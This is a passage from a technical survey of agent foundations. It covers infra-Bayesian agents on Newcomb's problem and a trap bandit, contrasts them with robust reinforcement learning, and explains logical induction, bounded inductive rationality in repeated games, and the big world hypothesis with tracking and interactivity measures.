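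This failure depends on the predictor responding to the policy. Bell and colleagues note that standard methods can handle the problem if the predictor instead guesses the action with a fixed accuracy α. Taking one box then earns 10α on average, and taking both earns 11 − 10α. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) found in an earlier experiment that unmodified learners chose the action with the highest expected utility in its version of Newcomb's problem.

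A harder test would hide the predictor's accuracy, α, from the agent. If the agent knows only that α is between 0.5 and 1 and may change from round to round, its worst-case average payoff is 5 if it always takes one box and 1 if it always takes both. Taking one box half the time earns an average of 5.5 at every accuracy, which is the best guarantee, so the infra-Bayesian agent would do that. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over α would at first always take one box. Against a perfect predictor, the infra-Bayesian agent would average 5.5 per round, while the Bayesian would earn 10. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* analyzes agents that face Newcomb's problem repeatedly, including versions with a noisy predictor.

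### A lever that may be a trap

In the third test, one lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the 0.7 lever is also a trap that sometimes loses 1,000. The reported results imply that each run lasted 100 pulls and that each pull of the trap lever had a 1% chance of setting off the trap. Pulling that lever in a risky world therefore yields 9.6 less on average than pulling the other.

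The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which lever gives more reward, but a Knightian mixture over whether the world is safe or risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with two kinds of Bayesian agent, a greedy one that always takes the action with the highest expected reward and one that uses posterior sampling. Regret here is the expected loss relative to the best policy in the true world.

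| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Posterior sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Posterior sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
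| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Posterior sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent and the greedy Bayesian with the right prior each pull the trap once in the median run. The greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior pulls it about 63 times. We would expect this from an agent that keeps pulling the trap until the first catastrophe proves that the world is risky, and then stops. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is 63%, close to the reported rate, and the median wait for the first one is 69 pulls.

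When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is 39.6, out of a possible 40 in a safe world. The agent learns which lever gives more reward and then avoids it, because in a risky world that lever would be the trap. It pulls the worse lever in 99 of 100 rounds. An agent that chose at random would have a regret of only 20.

A Bayesian doesn't need a very accurate prior to avoid the trap. If the probability of a risky world is r, the higher-reward lever has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10r per pull and the other has 0.3, so a Bayesian who has identified the levers avoids the trap whenever r is above 4%. A Bayesian who started with equal weights on safe and risky worlds would behave much like the infra-Bayesian agent. The experiment used a prior of 1% on risky worlds when their true share was 99%.

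An infra-Bayesian agent could be less cautious if it gave prior weights to several credal sets. Suppose one set contains only safe worlds and another contains both safe and unsafe worlds. If the second set has weight 1%, the better-paying lever is worth 0.6 and the agent pulls it. If the weight is 5%, the lever is worth 0.2 and the agent avoids it. The threshold is again 4%, so the agent's designer faces much the same choice as someone choosing a Bayesian prior.

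Aryal and colleagues call the Bayesian's 1% prior severely misspecified. But the agent's hypotheses included the true kind of world, so the experiment tests a badly weighted class rather than one that omits the truth. The infra-Bayesian agent's pessimism protects it only against possibilities in its set. If both levers were traps, which no hypothesis allows, the agent would respond to a catastrophe on one lever by switching to the other and expecting to be safe. A catastrophe there would reduce the scale of every pair to zero, and rescaling would require dividing by zero.

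### Linear regret and the choice of benchmark

Aryal and colleagues concede that their agent's regret still grows linearly with time. This doesn't contradict the √T bounds Kosoy proved, because she measures regret against the best worst-case value rather than the best policy for the true odds.

In the bandit with uncertain odds, that value is 0.4 per round. Lever 2's average reward is always at least that much, so the agent has no regret by Kosoy's measure, even if it earns 0.3 less per round than the better lever would give. Kosoy's agents also have to learn which credal set applies, while Aryal and colleagues gave theirs the right set at the start of each test.

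### How this differs from robust reinforcement learning

Researchers in robust reinforcement learning have studied worst-case planning since the mid-2000s. They usually start from a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes the robust version, in which the agent knows only that these probabilities lie in some set. The agent looks for the policy with the highest discounted reward under the worst member of the set. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) also allows for uncertain rewards.

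With a single state, this covers the bandit with uncertain odds, where a robust agent would also always pull lever 2. Aryal and colleagues compared their agents only with Bayesian ones, so their results don't show an advantage over robust methods.

Infra-Bayesian agents and standard robust methods differ on the trap bandit. Standard robust methods assume rectangularity, which in its simplest form means that the worst case for each state and action can be chosen independently. Grand-Clément explains that this assumption makes it possible to compute optimal policies efficiently. But on the trap bandit it means that either lever could be the trap, so both are worth −9.3 and the agent has no reason to prefer one. The infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses describe both levers together, so if lever 1 pays often, the agent can infer that lever 1 is the one that might be a trap. A robust agent could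 do this too if it gave up rectangularity, but it would lose the assumption behind the standard algorithms.

In a common version of robust learning, studied in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026), the uncertainty set consists of all models within a fixed distance of a central model, such as a simulator. The agent learns the central model from samples, while the size of the set stays fixed. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead have several sets of different shapes and learn which fit its observations. Robust methods usually assume that the environment doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so they don't cover a predictor like the one in Newcomb's problem.

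Earlier learning agents also used several priors. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes ambiguity-averse agents, which prefer known odds to unknown ones, and notes that no single prior reproduces all their choices. Infra-Bayesianism adds the offsets, which keep an agent from abandoning its plan after an observation.

### A test with the truth left out

Aryal and colleagues have published their code and say they have begun some of the follow-up work, which they hope will extend the agent to decisions with several steps. No independent replication seems to have appeared yet.

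A replication could test an actual case of misspecification, such as the earlier learner that considered only coins with heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 and lost about 490 betting on 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. Replacing its prior with a Knightian mixture of the same two coins wouldn't help. The coins are mirror images, so the Bayesian's policy earns the same under both. It also has the best average, so no policy can have a better worst case. The infra-Bayesian agent can therefore do no better by its worst-case criterion than place the same bets, which would lose the same amount on the fair coin.

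The wider hypothesis described earlier, which lets the probability of heads vary between 0.4 and 0.6 from toss to toss, would avoid the loss. But it has far too many corners to store, so the program would have to find the worst case one toss at a time.

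## Logical induction and agents that test hypotheses by results

Infra-Bayesian guarantees still require a true hypothesis, though it may describe only part of the world. Two other theories drop this requirement and judge an agent only against strategies that can be computed efficiently. In logical induction, an agent's probabilities are acceptable if no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from them while risking only a limited amount. In the theory of bounded inductive rationality, an agent must earn at least as much reward as any efficient hypothesis that delivers at least the reward it predicts.

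### Probabilities as prices

An ideal Bayesian knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, for example, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability make a statement at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a Bayesian who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of the digit, without calculating it. An agent with limited computing power needs probabilities for statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as one way to assign them.

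In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) treat the agent's probabilities as prices. Every sentence in a formal language has a share that is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if false. If the agent gives a sentence probability 0.3 on some day, anyone may buy or sell its shares at 0.3 that day. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems. On day n, for example, it might list every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

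A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, given the prices so far. An efficient trader's running time on day n is at most a fixed power of n. Since many sentences remain undecided, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares in every plausible world, meaning every way of labeling sentences true or false that fits the theorems proved so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible profits are not. The agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

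Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 and the proof appears on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day never risks more than 5, and after 1,000 days it has gained 500. The agent can prevent these gains only by raising the price.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose there is a proof that at least one of two sentences is true, but no proof of either. Ten shares of each, at prices of 0.2 and 0.3, cost 5 and are worth at least 10 in every plausible world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if a market paid only when a proof appeared, its prices would only reflect whether sentences can be proved.

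### Finding prices that no trader can beat

The agent's prices depend on what traders will do, and traders respond to the prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 0.5. A trader that could buy whenever the price was below 0.5 and sell otherwise would then profit at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at 0.49 and sells at 0.51 must then do neither at some price in between.

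Their algorithm works in three steps:

1. It takes a growing list of efficient traders and scales down their orders so that each stays within a budget.
2. It combines these orders into a single large trader, built so that it exploits any market that some efficient trader exploits.
3. It looks for prices at which the large trader can't gain.

The proof that such prices exist uses a rule that raises the price of every sentence the large trader buys and lowers the price of every sentence it sells, while keeping all prices between 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at 1 and sells only at 0, so it can't make a profit. A computer can find prices close enough to these for the proof to work.

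The search is extremely slow. Trying every combination of prices for only 20 sentences, in steps of 0.01, would take about 10^40 checks.

### Betting on distant digits of pi

For each day n, take the sentence "digit A(n) of pi is a 7", where A(n) is the Ackermann function with both inputs equal to n. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is too large to write out. Nobody knows an efficient way to predict such digits, but about one in ten should be a 7.

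Suppose the agent keeps pricing these sentences at 0.15. A trader with 1 to spend could bet a third of its money on "not a 7" at 0.85 per share, wait until the digit is known, and then bet a third of its money again. Its money grows by 5.9% when it wins and shrinks by a third when it loses. If it wins 900 of 1,000 bets, its money grows by a factor of about 54,000, and it never risks more than the 1 it started with. The trader must wait between bets because, until a digit is known, there is a plausible world in which it loses.

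A logical inductor can't allow this, so its price for sentence n on day n must approach 0.10. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any sequence in which no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subset with a different frequency of true sentences. But the trader in this example would have to wait for the fourth digit before betting again, and no physical computer could calculate that digit. The proof shows that a bad price can't last forever, but the correction may come too late for anyone to see.

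Good prices can also look bad for a long time. Garrabrant and colleagues group sentences into clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where a single unpredictable digit determines whether all the sentences in a cluster are true. The right price for each sentence is 0.5. But the tenth cluster has a billion sentences, so by the end of it at least 90% of all the sentences so far have the same truth value, and an agent that priced them all at 0.5 looks badly calibrated.

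### What the agent learns about itself

Logical inductors can learn patterns long before anyone proves the individual cases. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. The probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to the program doing so on input n approaches 1 as n grows, even if running the program would take far longer than n days. The sum of its probabilities for the three outputs also approaches 1.

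The same applies to sentences about the agent's own prices. Suppose that for each day n there is a sentence "today's price of sentence n is above 0.7". The agent's probability for these sentences approaches 1 on days when the price is above 0.7 by more than a margin that shrinks over time, and approaches 0 on days when the price is below 0.7 by more than that margin.

Sentences that contradict the agent's forecasts are harder to forecast. The contrary environment, for example, outputs the opposite of whatever the agent forecasts. A logical inductor's price for the sentence "the next bit is 1" approaches 0.5, although any forecast in this environment is wrong by at least 0.5 every time. The price stays so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can tell whether it is above or below.

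Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the agent comes to trust its future beliefs. Roughly, if it were told that it would later give a sentence a probability above 95%, it would give that sentence at least about 95% now. The exact theorem makes an exception for self-contradicting sentences, where the agent can foresee its own mistakes.

An ordinary program can compute a logical inductor's prices on any given day, but not a reflective oracle's answers. In the limit of unlimited time, the inductor's prices also dominate Solomonoff's universal prior, so the agent gives every computable sequence of observations positive probability. It ends up with something like a grain of truth without needing a true hypothesis at the start.

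### Hypotheses that promise rewards

Logical induction produces probabilities, not actions. An agent could use them to choose the action with the highest expected reward, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, note that this fails because it is hard to judge what would happen if the agent acted differently. If the agent never pulls a lever, bets on what reward the lever would have given are never settled.

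Their own theory uses only rewards the agent actually receives. In each round, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It cares only about the current round. A hypothesis recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it satisfies two conditions:

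- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent tests it infinitely often by following its recommendation. In these tests, the total shortfall between promised and actual rewards must grow without limit.

A hypothesis that always delivers its promised rewards never has a shortfall, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some round on, the agent's estimates must be at least as high as the promised rewards, and by the first condition, so must its average reward. The agent can act differently from the hypothesis as long as it earns as much.

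Suppose the agent can either take a sure payment, which alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, or bet that a distant binary digit of pi is 1. If it can't predict the digits, the bet is worth 0.5 on average. One hypothesis promises the sure payment, and others promise slightly less than 0.5 for the bet. Together they force the agent's average reward up to 0.55, which it can reach only by betting when the payment is 0.4 and taking the payment when it is 0.6.

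Hypotheses must promise rewards because comparing only the rewards they earn can mislead the agent. Suppose the agent chooses between 0.3 and 0.4 in some rounds and between 0.6 and 0.9 in others. If it tests "take the larger number" only in the low rounds and "take the smaller number" only in the high rounds, the better rule earns 0.4 and the worse one earns 0.6. A hypothesis that promises 0.4 in the low rounds and 0.9 in the high rounds avoids this problem because the agent compares the hypothesis's rewards with its promises rather than with another rule's rewards.

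### Doing well without low regret

Some environments depend on the agent's own choice. In one example, a safe option pays 0.5 and a risky one pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew the value of both options would always want to switch. A BRIA learns to take the safe option almost every time, because a hypothesis that promises 0.5 for it never fails. Its regret is 0.5 per round, since the risky option would have paid 1. The expert-advice bounds therefore can't hold here unless the agent randomizes in a way the environment can't predict.

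Oesterheld and colleagues also doubt that low regret is the right goal. In their version of Newcomb's problem, option 1 pays 0.25 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent chooses it, and option 2 pays p/4 more than option 1. Always choosing option 1 earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while always choosing option 2 earns only 0.25 with no regret.

### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA with an auction. Each hypothesis has some money and receives a small allowance every round. It bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money and loses influence.

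The auction takes only slightly longer to run than the hypotheses themselves. But if the class contains every program within some limit on running time, a BRIA for that class can't run within the limit. Otherwise, some hypothesis in the class could always promise a reward of 1 and recommend an option the agent doesn't take, and the agent would never test it.

Two BRIAs that use the same class of hypotheses are therefore outside each other's class, as two AIXI agents are. This is not a problem for BRIAs, because the auction satisfies both conditions for any sequence of rewards, including one that depends on another agent.

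### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose Ann and Ben are BRIAs who repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0. (Scaling these to lie between 0 and 1 changes nothing.) An example based on Oesterheld and colleagues' proof shows that they can cooperate in almost every round, even though each cares only about the current round and might therefore be expected to defect.

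Both always estimate a reward of 2.5. A shared random draw determines what happens in each round:

| Share of rounds | Ann | Ben | Whose hypotheses are tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | cooperates | cooperates | nobody's |
| 1% | cooperates | defects | Ann's |
| 1% | defects | defects | Ann's |
| 1% | defects | cooperates | Ben's |
| 1% | defects | defects | Ben's |

Each earns 2.95 on average, so neither overestimates its reward. Suppose one of Ann's hypotheses recommends defecting and promises 5. She tests it about ten times in 1,000 rounds, always when Ben also defects, so it earns 1 each time and falls short by about 40 in total. A hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 3 earns 0 in its tests and falls short by about 30. Every hypothesis that promises more than 2.5 fails in the same way, so Ann has no reason to change.

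This works only because Ben defects exactly when Ann is testing. If she tested at times he couldn't foresee, defecting would earn her nearly 5, and a hypothesis that promised at least 4.5 for it would pass her tests. She would then have to raise her estimate and start defecting. As with a shared reflective oracle, the example assumes the players are already coordinated.

### Why the folk theorem predicts so little

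Oesterheld and colleagues prove what they call a folk theorem, after the game theory results showing that repeated play can support many outcomes. A player's pure maxmin payoff is the most they can guarantee with a single fixed action. If a pattern of play gives each player an average payoff strictly above their pure maxmin payoff, some pair of BRIAs converges to play arbitrarily close to that pattern. Conversely, every BRIA whose class contains the simplest hypotheses earns at least its pure maxmin payoff in the long run.

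In the prisoner's dilemma, that payoff is 1:

| Long-run play | Ann's average | Ben's average | Can BRIAs come close to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | yes |
| They take turns defecting alone | 2.5 | 2.5 | yes |
| Ann defects alone in half the rounds, and both cooperate in the rest | 4 | 1.5 | yes |
| Ann always defects and Ben always cooperates | 5 | 0 | no |

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem gives a stronger prediction, because play has to approach an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of the continuation game. With a discount factor of 0.1, for example, cooperating lowers a player's current payoff by at least 1 and can add at most 0.44 to the value of later rounds. Players who satisfy the theorem's assumptions must therefore end up defecting almost always. BRIAs, which give later rounds no weight, may defect or cooperate.

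Games between patient players have many equilibria, so the difference in payoffs is smaller in those games. But Kalai and Lehrer's players must also come to forecast each other accurately, which BRIAs need not do.

The guarantee is weaker still in matching pennies, because the pure maxmin payoff is the worst possible payoff. Two BRIAs, Ann and Ben, could settle into a pattern in which Ann wins 99% of rounds. Ben would do better if he could also choose to toss an unpredictable coin, because a BRIA learns to earn at least the average payoff of such an option.

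Oesterheld and colleagues consider the folk theorem an advantage, since it allows cooperation where fictitious play and regret minimization lead to defection. But the theorem also makes their theory hard to test, because nearly every outcome is consistent with it. The theory's main advantage over Kalai and Lehrer's is that it doesn't require a grain of truth.

### What the limits leave open

The main guarantees of both theories concern behavior over infinite time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so one could give every sentence probability zero for the first million days. They say that the properties they prove hold only in the limit or with "poor convergence bounds", and they call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human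 Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a task requires, and lists providing them as a way to improve it.

A BRIA could likewise choose badly for its first million rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could specify how an agent should best use, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem, so they settle for agents that learn to choose well in the limit.

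Particular algorithms can still have finite-time guarantees. In the auction, the agent's total overestimation after any number of rounds can't exceed the total allowance given to the hypotheses so far. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, hypothesis number i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n, so the agent's average overestimation after 1,000 rounds is at most about 0.012.

But this allowance makes the agent very slow to test hypotheses far down the list. The tenth hypothesis would need about 3 × 10^21 rounds to save enough to bid 0.5. With an allowance of 1/(√n × i²), the same hypothesis would need only about 660 rounds, but the limit on average overestimation after 1,000 rounds would rise to 0.10.

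## The big world hypothesis and agents simulated inside their environment

Logical inductors and BRIAs don't need a true hypothesis, but their guarantees rely on the agent considering more and more traders or hypotheses over time. A real program has a fixed amount of memory and has to use it well. In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, reinforcement learning researchers at the University of Alberta, published a paper on the big world hypothesis, which holds that for many problems the world is so much larger than the agent that the agent can't represent the best policy. According to the summary of an earlier talk by Javed in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023*, the agent couldn't do so even with infinite data. Such an agent should keep adjusting an approximate solution to its recent experience instead of settling on one solution. Researchers call this tracking.

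### A learner with one parameter

Sutton, Koop and Silver showed in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007) that tracking can help even when the rules of the world don't change. Their simplest example, which Koop calls the Half-Moon World in *Investigating Experience* (2008), has ten black squares in a row and ten white squares in a row. At each step the agent either moves at random to a neighboring square or looks at the color of the square it is on. Before each look, it forecasts the probability that the square is black.

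The agent can't tell which square it is on, and its whole memory is one number, w. Its forecast is

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)).

After each look, it adds α(s − y) to w, where s is 1 for black and 0 for white, and α is the step size. In the long run half the looks show black, so the best fixed w is 0. The forecast is then always 1/2, and the log loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, per look.

Suppose a learner with α = 4 starts at w = 0 and sees black ten times, then white ten times.

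| Look | Color | Forecast of black | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | black | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | black | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 10 | black | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 11 | white | 0.98 | 3.84 |
| 12 | white | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 20 | white | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The learner's total loss over the twenty looks is 6.09, compared with 13.86 for the best fixed setting. Its loss is high when the color changes, but the learner recovers within two looks.

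Koop simulated learners with many step sizes. When the agent looked on 80% of steps, the best step size gave a loss of 0.10 per look. The loss rose to 0.24 when it looked on half the steps and to 0.45 when it looked on a fifth of them, because the agent wandered farther between looks and the last color predicted the next one less well. Very large step sizes did worse than the fixed forecast. If the colors alternated at every look, the loss of the learner with α = 4 would settle at about 1.86 per look.

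Slower updating helped the earlier learner that considered only biases of 0.4 and 0.6 for a fair coin, because the tosses were independent and recent ones were no more informative than old ones. In the Half-Moon World, the latest observation is the most informative. An agent with enough memory to store a probability for each of the twenty squares could do better than the tracker, so tracking makes up for a lack of memory.

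Koop also describes an experiment with Go on a 5×5 board. One program learned a single way of evaluating positions and kept it. The other started each game knowing nothing and learned as it played, by simulating play from each position it reached. The second program won most of the games, although it spent less time learning overall.

### Putting the limit into bits

Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, express an agent's limits as an information budget, building on a 2023 paper by some of the same researchers. The agent's memory at time t, U, depends only on its previous memory and the latest observation. The budget is

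I(H; U) ≤ c,

where H is everything the agent has observed so far and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An agent that remembers exactly the last ten tosses of a fair coin uses ten bits. Its error is the average relative entropy between the true forecast given the whole history and the best forecast given only its memory.

Kumar and colleagues prove that this error is the sum of two parts. The first, forgetting, is information about the future that was in the old memory but is in neither the new memory nor the latest observation. The second, implasticity, is information about the future in the latest observation that the agent fails to store. Discarding information that is irrelevant to the future therefore does not increase the error.

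Suppose the environment tosses coins A and B once and then shows the results in turn forever: A, B, A, B and so on. An agent has a budget of one bit.

- If it stores A and never changes its memory, it forecasts A perfectly and B not at all. Its average error is half a bit per step, all from implasticity.
- If it always stores the latest result, it never knows the one that comes next. Its average error is one bit per step, all from forgetting.

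The agent that stops learning does better, even though the world is too big for it. Being small is therefore not enough to make continual learning worthwhile. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that in some environments the best small agent may settle down, so they propose two conditions for an artificial "big world" in which to test learning programs:

1. **No diminishing returns.** The lowest achievable error shrinks as 1/c^k for some fixed k. With k = 1, ten times the capacity gives a tenth of the error.
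2. **No end to learning.** The best agent with a finite budget keeps storing new information forever.

The first condition resembles the scaling laws for language models, in which error falls as a power of the computing resources used. But the studies that found these laws measured the error of trained networks on new data, so they are not evidence for the second condition.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate both conditions with Rule 110, a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbor is 1, unless the cell and both neighbors are all 1. With an infinite row, this rule can carry out any computation. In the experiment, a neural network received 16 of the row's 32 cells as input and had to predict the values of those 16 up to 16 steps later. For the longer predictions, doubling the network's size roughly halved its error. Some networks gradually stopped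 learning, and for the longer predictions they needed a method that pulls their weights back toward the starting values.

The experiment used the depth and width of the network as a stand-in for the information budget. The budget itself is very hard to measure because mutual information depends on every history the agent might have had and the memory each would have produced. For a network trained on 1,000 random bits, there are about 10^301 such histories.

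The budget also does not limit computation. The Rule 110 experiment started from a known list of states and involved no randomness, so the history added no information. By the formal definition, an agent with no memory would forecast the sequence perfectly. The networks made errors because they couldn't work out the consequences of the rule, which is the kind of ignorance that logical induction is meant to handle.

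### A world that runs the agent

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, object that the information budget is hard to measure or enforce outside simple cases, and that a fixed limit makes it pointless to build a larger agent. They remove the explicit limit and place the agent inside the environment, which they require to have two properties:

- **Universality:** the environment can carry out any computation that a computer can.
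- **Locality:** the environment consists of cells that all follow the same rule, and each cell's next value depends only on a finite number of cells around it.

One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends on its own color and those of its eight neighbors. A cell's color one step ahead depends on a block of 9 cells, two steps ahead on 25, and ten steps ahead on 441. Forecasting a patch of the grid further ahead therefore requires knowing more of its surroundings.

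The agent is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible internal states, whereas AIXI has no limit on its computation. The agent consists of grid cells, some of which hold its input, some its output and the rest its internal state. The environment's rule carries out every step of the agent's learning and decision-making. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the outside world can affect the internal cells only through the input cells, this arrangement is equivalent to a standard reinforcement learning problem in which an agent sees only part of its environment's state.

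They then show that some behavior is always beyond the agent:

1. An agent with ten internal cells of two colors has 1,024 possible internal states.
2. If its input stays the same, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps, and from then on it repeats itself.
3. It therefore can't output a 1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on and a 0 at all other steps, because the gaps between the 1s keep growing.

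A larger agent takes longer to repeat itself but still fails at the same task. The environment has unlimited room, so it can run a program that succeeds. An agent of any size is therefore too small for this world. An agent inside the grid also can't be arbitrarily small, and each of its steps may take several steps of the environment, so it can't observe the world in full detail or at full speed.

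This proof applies to every finite machine, wherever it is. It shows there is always something the agent can't do, but not that doing it would earn any reward. In the two-lever example, an agent needs only enough memory to record which lever is better.

### What interactivity measures

Lewandowski and colleagues therefore give the agent a goal that depends on its size, which they call interactivity. The complexity K of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Over the next T steps, interactivity is

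K(future behavior) − K(future behavior, given past behavior).

It is high when the agent's future behavior is complicated but its past explains most of it. The table gives rough values for an agent that outputs a 0 or 1 at each step.

| Next 1,000 actions | Complexity | Complexity given the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| all zeros | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| new random bits | 1,000 | 1,000 | near 0 |
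| a repeat of its last 1,000 random bits | 1,000 | near 0 | 1,000 |

They prove that an agent's maximum interactivity lies between a fixed fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, up to constants. They also propose, in a thesis they call speculative, that interactivity measures an agent's capability to keep adapting.

The last row of the table is a problem for this thesis. A machine that repeatedly plays a stored tape of 1,000 random bits has nearly the highest interactivity that 1,000 bits of memory allow, but it never learns anything.

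A second version of the measure avoids this problem. Because K can't be computed in general, Lewandowski and colleagues replace complexity with prediction error. The agent includes a predictor of its own future behavior. Over the next T steps, one copy of the predictor stays frozen while another keeps learning, and interactivity is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. A predictor that had already learned the tape would not improve with further learning, so the tape machine's interactivity would be zero.

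### Why stopping is suboptimal, and for which agents

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent that seeks to maximize this second measure is limited by its capacity, and that if it stops learning, it does worse than it could. They consider the agent's predictor and policy separately. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and interactivity is zero. If the policy stops changing, the agent's behavior follows a fixed rule that the predictor can learn, and the gap between the copies shrinks.

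The first half of the argument follows almost directly from the definition. The second half follows less strictly, because a predictor may be too simple to learn a fixed rule. The rules of the Half-Moon World never change, but a one-parameter learner there always does better by continuing to adapt. An agent whose fixed policy produced a similar sequence could keep its interactivity above zero forever.

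The theorem also covers only agents that seek interactivity. If one lever always gives a reward of 0.5 and no other lever gives more, an agent that seeks reward loses nothing by pulling that lever forever and learning nothing else. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could learn any other behavior of equal or lower interactivity, including the behavior that maximizes reward. They offer no proof, and their claim would not imply that an agent must keep learning to maximize reward.

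### Networks that predict their own actions

Their experiment uses the second measure to test neural networks. The agent's action is a list of 1,000 numbers, and it observes only its previous action. A network chooses each action, and a simple linear predictor estimates a discounted sum of future actions. At every step, the program simulates the next ten actions, compares the frozen and learning copies of the predictor, and adjusts the network to widen the gap between them.

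Lewandowski and colleagues compared a deep ReLU network with a deep linear network. Each layer of the ReLU network sets negative values to zero before passing its output on, which lets the network represent complicated functions. The linear network omits this step, so it can compute only what a single linear layer could. Although the ReLU network was more flexible, its interactivity collapsed and its actions had no predictable structure. The linear network sustained its interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave, which a fixed linear predictor could follow only for a short time.

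Making the linear networks wider helped a little, and making them deeper helped a lot. Depth lets a linear network change its function faster, but doesn't let it represent more functions. So the experiment suggests that how quickly a network can change matters more for this task than how much it can represent.

Lewandowski and colleagues connect the collapse to loss of plasticity, the tendency of some networks to become worse at learning the longer they train. They cite a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, and 2025 work of their own, as evidence that linear methods avoid it. They also suggest that unstable training could account for part of the difference. The networks had at most four layers, but training them through ten simulated steps is like training a network of 40 layers, which can be unstable.

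The agent observes only its own actions, so the experiment has no outside world that could be bigger than the agent. Lewandowski and colleagues consider this an advantage because the test needs no data and becomes harder as the learner improves. The results are therefore evidence about how networks train, but not about whether real environments are big in the sense of the hypothesis.

### Predictions about real learners

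Experimenters can test this approach on ordinary programs more easily than they can test most of the Bayesian theories, because they don't need to know the true probabilities or the learner's prior. They can copy a trained network, freeze one copy, let the other continue learning from the same data, and compare their errors after any number of steps. If the world is big for that network, the learning copy should continue to have lower error than the frozen one indefinitely.

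Loss of plasticity is also easier to study this way. The Bayesian theorems don't predict it, because they assume the agent carries out every update exactly. The big world hypothesis doesn't predict it either, but implies that it will hurt the agent's performance.

The Bayesian theories offer stronger guarantees when their assumptions hold. They can bound the total forecasting error, while the big world hypothesis does not predict how large the advantage of tracking will be. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because nobody can measure how big a world is for a given network. If the frozen copy did just as well, a defender could reply that the world was too small. Kumar and colleagues say that the worlds in many existing tests of continual learning are too small, because a large enough network gains little from growing further.

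It is also unclear what counts as learning. The update rule in the Half-Moon World never changes, so we could call w the program's memory instead of its parameter. The tracker is then a fixed program that stores roughly its last observation. A network with frozen weights and working memory could do the same. If that counts as learning, the advice never to stop learning just means that an agent should use its memory.

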